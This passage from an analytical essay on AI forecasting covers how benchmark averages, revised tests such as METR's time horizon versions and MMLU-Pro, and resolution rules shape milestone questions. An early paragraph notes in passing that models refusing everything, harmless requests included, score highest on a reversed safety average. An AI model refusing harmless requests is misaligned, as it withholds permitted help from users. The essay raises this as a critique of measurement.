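To measure this effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to predict the full average from 25 well-chosen questions for models held out of the fitting. If an average reflects one underlying trait, a few good questions should be enough to rank the models. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the predicted and real rankings correlated at 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three tests pointed the same way, raised the correlation to 0.96. The same reversal also helped with the average of all eight tests, where the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 randomly chosen questions.

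The reversed average is easier to measure, but it isn't a better measure of safety, because models that refuse everything, including harmless requests, score highest. Someone who wants a model to be both careful and helpful has good reason to keep the two scores in their original directions and require a minimum on each. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total. They also point out that similar benchmarks give one behaviour extra weight, as a split test does.

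Scores on capability tests mostly rise together, so cancellation is a smaller danger for AI milestones, but it does occur. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They found one strong general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher. After controlling for that factor, they found that models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on a test of following instructions but worse on a test of reasoning about long stories.

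They also ranked the models by the general factor instead of the average score, after correcting for differences in who had made the models and how. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Many entries on the leaderboard are slightly altered copies of the same few models, so the top is crowded and small corrections can reorder it. Still, the choice of method made the most difference at the very top, and a milestone question is about the best system.

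### Which weights for which purpose

Estimated weights are the best choice for predicting a model's score on another test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses whatever results exist, accounts for benchmark difficulty and remains usable when a benchmark saturates. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will reach 80% on a new mathematics test can use it as described above, or use Epoch AI's separate mathematics index, which should be less affected by differences between subjects.

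The same index is a poor definition of general intelligence. It measures what existing benchmarks have in common, so an ability that few of them test has little influence, however important it is. It also lets strong results on some tests offset weak results on others. If four tests had the same difficulty and slope, the index would rank systems in the same order as their plain average, and A's 20 would count against it no more than it does there. To define generality, people have to decide which abilities count and by how much, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, and state those debatable weights so that readers can challenge them.

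The full list of scores shows the weakest ability better than any aggregate does. Among aggregates, the lowest score comes closest, and it is the right measure when every ability is indispensable. However, one badly written test can keep it low for years. It also ignores progress everywhere else, which is why Fourati rejects it as a measure of progress. A geometric mean is a compromise, provided that no score is near zero.

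A question writer can also combine an average with a minimum. Requiring an average of at least 75 and no score below 50 would pass B and fail A. A system with scores of 90, 90, 90 and 60 would also pass, even though one score is below 75. The exam condition in question 5121 combined an average with a minimum until its minimum for each subject was removed.

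## 2026: replacing a withdrawn test by statistical linking or by a rule written in advance

When organisers withdraw a component test, a weighted index can usually continue with the remaining tests, but a question that requires passing every test needs a substitute or a ruling. Analysts can estimate which score on a newer test is equivalent to the old pass mark. The question's author can also write a rule in advance for what happens if a test is withdrawn.

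### Linking scores through shared systems

Linking relies on systems that took both tests. If a dozen models have scores on the old version and the new one, an analyst can plot the pairs, fit a line and read off the new score that corresponds to the old pass mark:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

Here g converts scores to a suitable scale, such as a logarithmic one. The constant α moves all the scores up or down, and the slope β stretches or shrinks the differences between systems. If β is 1, every system's score shifts by the same amount, so one correction works for all of them. If β is 1.2, the gap between any two systems is 20% wider on the new test.

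The answer also depends on the scale. Percentages are often converted to logits, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose a new test lowers every system's logit by 1. A system that scored 90% on the old test gets 77% on the new one, and a system that scored 80% gets 60%. The slope is 1 on the logit scale, but in percentages the gap between the two systems grows from 10 points to 17, so the slope is about 1.7.

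Both lines fit these two systems perfectly, but an old pass mark of 60% becomes 36% on the new test with the logit line and 25% with the plain line. A link is much safer when some of the shared systems score above the pass mark and others below it.

### Costa's audit of the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the data, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026.

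One common kind of forecast predicts a model's capabilities from its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. This requires data on both compute and capability for the same systems, but only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

| Type of system | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
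| Downloadable weights | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Companies rarely disclose the compute behind closed models, and none of the closed 2026 releases in the sample has a compute estimate. METR's horizons in the sample are all for closed models, so no 2026 release in the sample has both a horizon and a compute estimate. More releases won't change this while both patterns continue.

Costa then tested how well two pairs of tests link. The first pair is versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon. METR replaced 1.0 in January 2026 with 1.1, which has more long tasks, drops some flawed tasks and runs on different software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the harness. Costa's comparison uses seven models.

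The second pair is MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in question 5121, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro.

| Link | Scale | Shared systems | Slope | 95% confidence interval | Systems needed to detect a 10% departure from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR 1.0 to 1.1 | Logarithm, base 2 | 7 | 1.206 | 1.021–1.390 | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Logit | 6 | 0.976 | 0.793–1.159 | 23 |

With the METR slope of 1.206, a model with twice another's horizon on version 1.0 has about 2.3 times its horizon on version 1.1 (2 to the power 1.206). A trend that doubled every seven months on version 1.0 would therefore double every 5.8 months on version 1.1 for the same models, with a confidence interval of 5.0 to 6.9 months. Leaving out any one model keeps the slope between 1.126 and 1.275.

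*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster trend was the most important news in the update. The post gives METR's old estimate of the doubling time as seven months and puts current growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Costa's slope is too small to explain all of that change, so most of it presumably reflects faster progress by recent models.

The slope for MMLU and MMLU-Pro is close to 1 on the logit scale, but 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. Costa calls this comparison a stress test because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. The two exams may not measure quite the same thing, which no choice of scale can correct.

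The last column of the table shows how weak both links are. With only six or seven shared systems, a stretch or shrinkage must be about 25% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting 10% would take 23 to 31 systems, assuming the same noise and spread of scores, though choosing systems from across the whole range could reduce that number. So the slope of 0.976 doesn't establish that MMLU-Pro merely shifts the scores.

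An error in the slope has a larger effect on models further from the typical shared system. For a model whose horizon is 16 times that system's, or four doublings longer, an error of 0.1 changes the converted horizon by 0.4 doublings, or about 32%. Milestone questions are usually about models with horizons far longer than the typical shared system's.

The public record also depends heavily on one organisation. Of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit, 52 came from METR's version 1.1. An error in METR's tasks or method may make all 52 wrong in the same direction.

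METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake found in early 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. A 20% reduction would turn a 12-hour horizon into 9.6 hours, so the answer to a question with a 10-hour threshold could change without anyone running a new test.

Costa's audit is the work of one author. Its 62 systems are a selection, so its percentages describe only that sample. The line fits also make no allowance for random errors in the old scores. Such errors normally flatten a line, so the true METR slope could be steeper than 1.206. METR had re-estimated 14 models, so a somewhat stronger comparison was probably possible.

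Costa proposes that evaluators run a fixed panel of models with downloadable weights on every new version. Anyone can keep copies of these models, so they can't disappear as some of METR's older ones did. But the best closed models are usually ahead of them, which leaves few shared systems near the top of the scale.

Epoch AI's index already includes a repaired test, FrontierMath. The old version had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the index rescales old scores to make the highest achievable score count as 100%, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. By that method, the 40.7% that settled the 2025 survey's FrontierMath question becomes 71%. If a model has scores on both versions, the index uses only the new one.

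A statistical link can connect different kinds of tests. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. If METR stopped publishing, a forecaster could use this relationship to estimate that a model 10 points above another had about four times its time horizon. The estimate would be good enough for a rough forecast, but hardly precise enough to resolve a question.

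### An informal substitution

People often replace one version of a test with another without estimating a link. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It forecast that AI would score 65% on OSWorld, the test of everyday computer tasks, in August 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review published that October, judged the forecast nearly right because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% in late September.

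But that score was on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test. After a reader, Aaron Staley, pointed this out, the reviewer corrected the post but still held that the two versions were interchangeable for this purpose.

Two systems mentioned in the discussion had scores on both versions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28% to 36%, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. Two shared systems are too few to link the versions. A straight line through these points slopes downwards and converts the 65% forecast to an absurd 18%.

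The reviewer relied instead on the human score, which was about 70% for both versions. A critic wondered whether anyone had tested people again or the makers had just kept the original figure of 72.36%. If they had kept it, the matching scores would be no evidence that the versions were equally hard.

How accurate the forecast looks depends on which version of the test is used. On the repaired version, an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% on 3 October, about a month later than forecast. The critic guessed that the best system would score about 56% on the original, nine points below the forecast, but later conceded that scores varied between the versions and that progress wasn't obviously slower than forecast.

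In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own work and found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the scenario's model. According to a footnote, this figure includes a correction for METR's change to version 1.1.

### Rules a question can state in advance

A question's author can avoid much of this argument by choosing a rule before anyone knows which answer it will favour. On Metaculus, such a rule also overrides the site's usual practice of looking for a functional equivalent. There are five main options.

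**Annulling the question** is simple, and nobody loses points because an organiser ran out of money, but it discards everyone's forecasts. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that annulment should be a last resort, and that traders lobbying for it may be a reason to refuse. People who expect to lose have an interest in a refund.

Metaculus warns about a related problem, in which a question has no clear way to resolve as No. If the only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment, a forecaster should enter a probability near 100% whatever they believe about the event.

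A rule written in advance can resolve the question as No if a test is withdrawn. This gives a definite result and takes no judgement, but the forecast is then partly about whether the test will be withdrawn, and readers may mistake it for a forecast only about AI.

The rule can name a successor test, whose score an administrator can look up in minutes. But a question written in 2020 couldn't name a test that didn't exist until 2025, and a successor is often harder. In the logit example, 90% on the old test is equivalent to 77% on the new one, so keeping the 90% pass mark would make the question much harder to satisfy.

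**Appoint a panel.** Experts can weigh evidence that the author never anticipated. They can also disagree or be too cautious.

Someone can pay to run the withdrawn test again, or a test very close to it. This provides actual evidence, but it is possible only if there is a budget and the test materials still exist.

AI Digest's 2026 survey combines several of these rules in its question about the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* reproduces the clause containing them. If Epoch AI changes its method, scale or set of benchmarks, the question uses the latest official scores at the end of the year. If the scores "change their meaning", the person resolving the question may adjust them to make them comparable with the old ones, or declare the result ambiguous. Eli Lifland, who resolved the 2025 survey, has the final say.

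The question's text refers to 37 benchmarks, but by September 2026 the index included 59. Because of the clause, the question can still use the published number, and nobody has to recalculate the old index from the original 37.

A change of scale would be harder to handle. Suppose Epoch AI moved the index's two fixed points from 130 and 150 to 100 and 200. The same model that scored 170 on the old scale would then score 300. Under the first part of the clause, the official 300 would count, putting the answer in the market's top band, "185 or more". The second part lets Lifland convert the score back to 170. He would surely do so, and here the conversion is exact, but the text doesn't clearly distinguish a new scale from a new meaning.

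A change of version can affect the answer even when the official figures are comparable. A trader on Manifold noticed that METR's version 1.1 had raised the estimates for late 2025, the starting point for the survey's question about doubling times. If a correction raises the starting horizon from 5 to 6 hours and the horizon at the end of the year is 24 hours, the doubling time rises from 5.3 to 6 months.

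### Who should decide

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a copy of the "long list of AI questions" that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned, relies heavily on panels. It proposes a "resolution council" to make subjective rulings on questions that have no other source. One question concerns the council's best estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run, and another concerns the Chinese government's total spending on training AI, which China is unlikely to publish.

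Such a council could also rule on a retired test by judging whether current systems would pass it. But its rulings can be no more reliable than its evidence. According to the list itself, a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters about the risk of human extinction from a future training run.

Metaculus has Resolution Councils too, but only for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. In *Question writing*, Metaculus also tells writers not to give a question's author authority over its resolution. Question 3479, from 2020, lets its author cast one of three votes and choose the other two voters, so it probably wouldn't pass review in that form today.

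*Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on LessWrong, compares the choice between fixed rules and judgement to a similar choice in accounting. American accounting standards have detailed rules that are meant to cover every case, while international ones rely more on principles that accountants apply to each case. Forecasters tend to want exact rules because their scores depend on them, while people who use the forecasts care more about whether the result matches what the question was meant to measure.

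The post's author objects to a popular clause that makes a question use the last published value if a source closes or changes its method. The clause is clear, but it can make the question worse by tying it to an out-of-date number. If the closing source recommends a replacement, the author would use it. The author also thinks that intent should decide between readings of unclear wording but never override clear wording.

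One reader replied that people disagree about which wording is clear, and had become much less comfortable using the prediction market Polymarket after it appeared to change its criteria for a US election. The objection is strong when thousands of strangers are forecasting. But no author can foresee every way a test might end over several decades, so a long-running question needs some room for judgement. Forecasters can predict the result more easily if the author names the judges and the standard they should apply in advance.

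### How the rule changes the forecast

Let r be the chance that the organisers retire a test before any system passes it, q the chance of a Yes if the test survives, and x the chance that the fall-back rule produces a Yes if it doesn't. Then

P(yes) = (1 − r) × q + r × x

Suppose r is 0.3 and q is 0.7. The first part of the formula is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the rule determines the rest.

| Rule | Chance of a Yes after retirement | Forecast |
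|---|---|---|
| Resolve as No | 0 | 0.49 |
| Use a harder successor | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Commission the test, with a 0.9 chance that someone runs it and a 0.8 chance of a pass | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Ask a panel that would say yes 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Annul | None, because there is no result | 0.70, conditional on survival |

The same beliefs about AI therefore lead to forecasts from 0.49 to 0.73. The rule cannot change the probability of a Yes by more than r, so it hardly matters for a test that is almost certain not to be withdrawn.

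The rule for retired tests matters much more when a question has several tests. If a question requires passing four independent tests with these odds, the chance of a Yes is 0.49⁴, or 6%, when a retired test counts as failed. With a panel for each retired test, it is 0.73⁴, or 28%. If retiring any one test annuls the question, the chance of getting a result is only 24%.

### When success causes retirement

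As with unreported scores, annulling a question is neutral only if the test was retired for reasons unrelated to AI progress. But organisers often replace a test because systems are about to pass it. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after models had solved most of its problems, and METR had to start designing longer tasks almost as soon as it released version 1.1.

Imagine 100 questions with the odds above. In 70 of them the test stays in use, and 49 of those resolve as Yes. In the other 30 the organisers retire the test. Suppose AI would have passed it by the deadline in 95% of these, or 28.5 cases. AI then acquires the ability in 49 + 28.5 = 77.5 cases out of 100, but only 70% of the questions that get a result resolve as Yes. If retirement counted as No, 49% of all the questions would resolve as Yes.

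Forecasters who said 70% on the annulled version would look perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the scored questions resolved as Yes. But anyone who used the results to judge the pace of AI progress would underestimate that pace. The panel in the table only reduces this bias, because it resolves 80% of the retired cases as Yes when the right figure is 95%.

Annulment can also make progress look too fast. If organisers cancel a contest because no program is good enough to attract entrants, the cancelled cases are the ones where AI was doing badly. If AI would have passed only 40% of the retired tests, the true figure is 61%, which is lower than the figure annulment gives.

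### The five rules applied to the Loebner criterion

The Loebner Prize seems to have ended for lack of money and organisers, so its retirement is weak evidence about AI in either direction. Question 3479 asks only for a test of the type that would win the silver medal, but it could have required the medal itself.

An annulment rule would have voided the whole question once it was clear that the contest wouldn't return, probably in 2020 or 2021. That would have included the conditions about Winograd problems, the SAT and Montezuma's Revenge, even though people could still run those tests. Metaculus did much the same with its separate question about the silver medal, which it resolved as ambiguous in October 2021.

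If retirement had counted as No, the date question would have resolved as later than 2200, the end of its range. Any median forecast from before the ruling would then have partly reflected expectations about the chatbot contest's finances.

The result under a successor rule would have depended on which test the question's author named. GPT-4.5 would have met the condition in March 2025 under Jones and Bergen's five-minute test with a pass mark of 50%, but the condition would apparently still be unmet in December 2026 under the two-hour adversarial test from question 5121. Statistical linking cannot show which of these tests is closer to the Loebner format, because no system has taken both the old contest and a modern test.

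The actual question has something close to a panel rule, since its author and two experts can decide a disputed claim. This rule has kept the question open but has not yet produced a date. Under the administrators' reading of the clause, GPT-4.5's games against novice judges aren't enough, so the panel would have to guess how the model would do against better-informed ones.

A commissioned test would have replaced the guess with a result, and could have been inexpensive. The old final took four judges and four human partners 100 minutes each, or about 13 hours in total, which would cost roughly $1,300 at $100 an hour. A larger version with 40 judges, each playing one 25-minute round with a different human partner, would cost about $3,300 and measure the success rate to within about 15 percentage points.

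A model would almost certainly have failed an annual test of this kind in 2020. The result for 2026 is much harder to guess, and would depend partly on how much help the model got with its persona.
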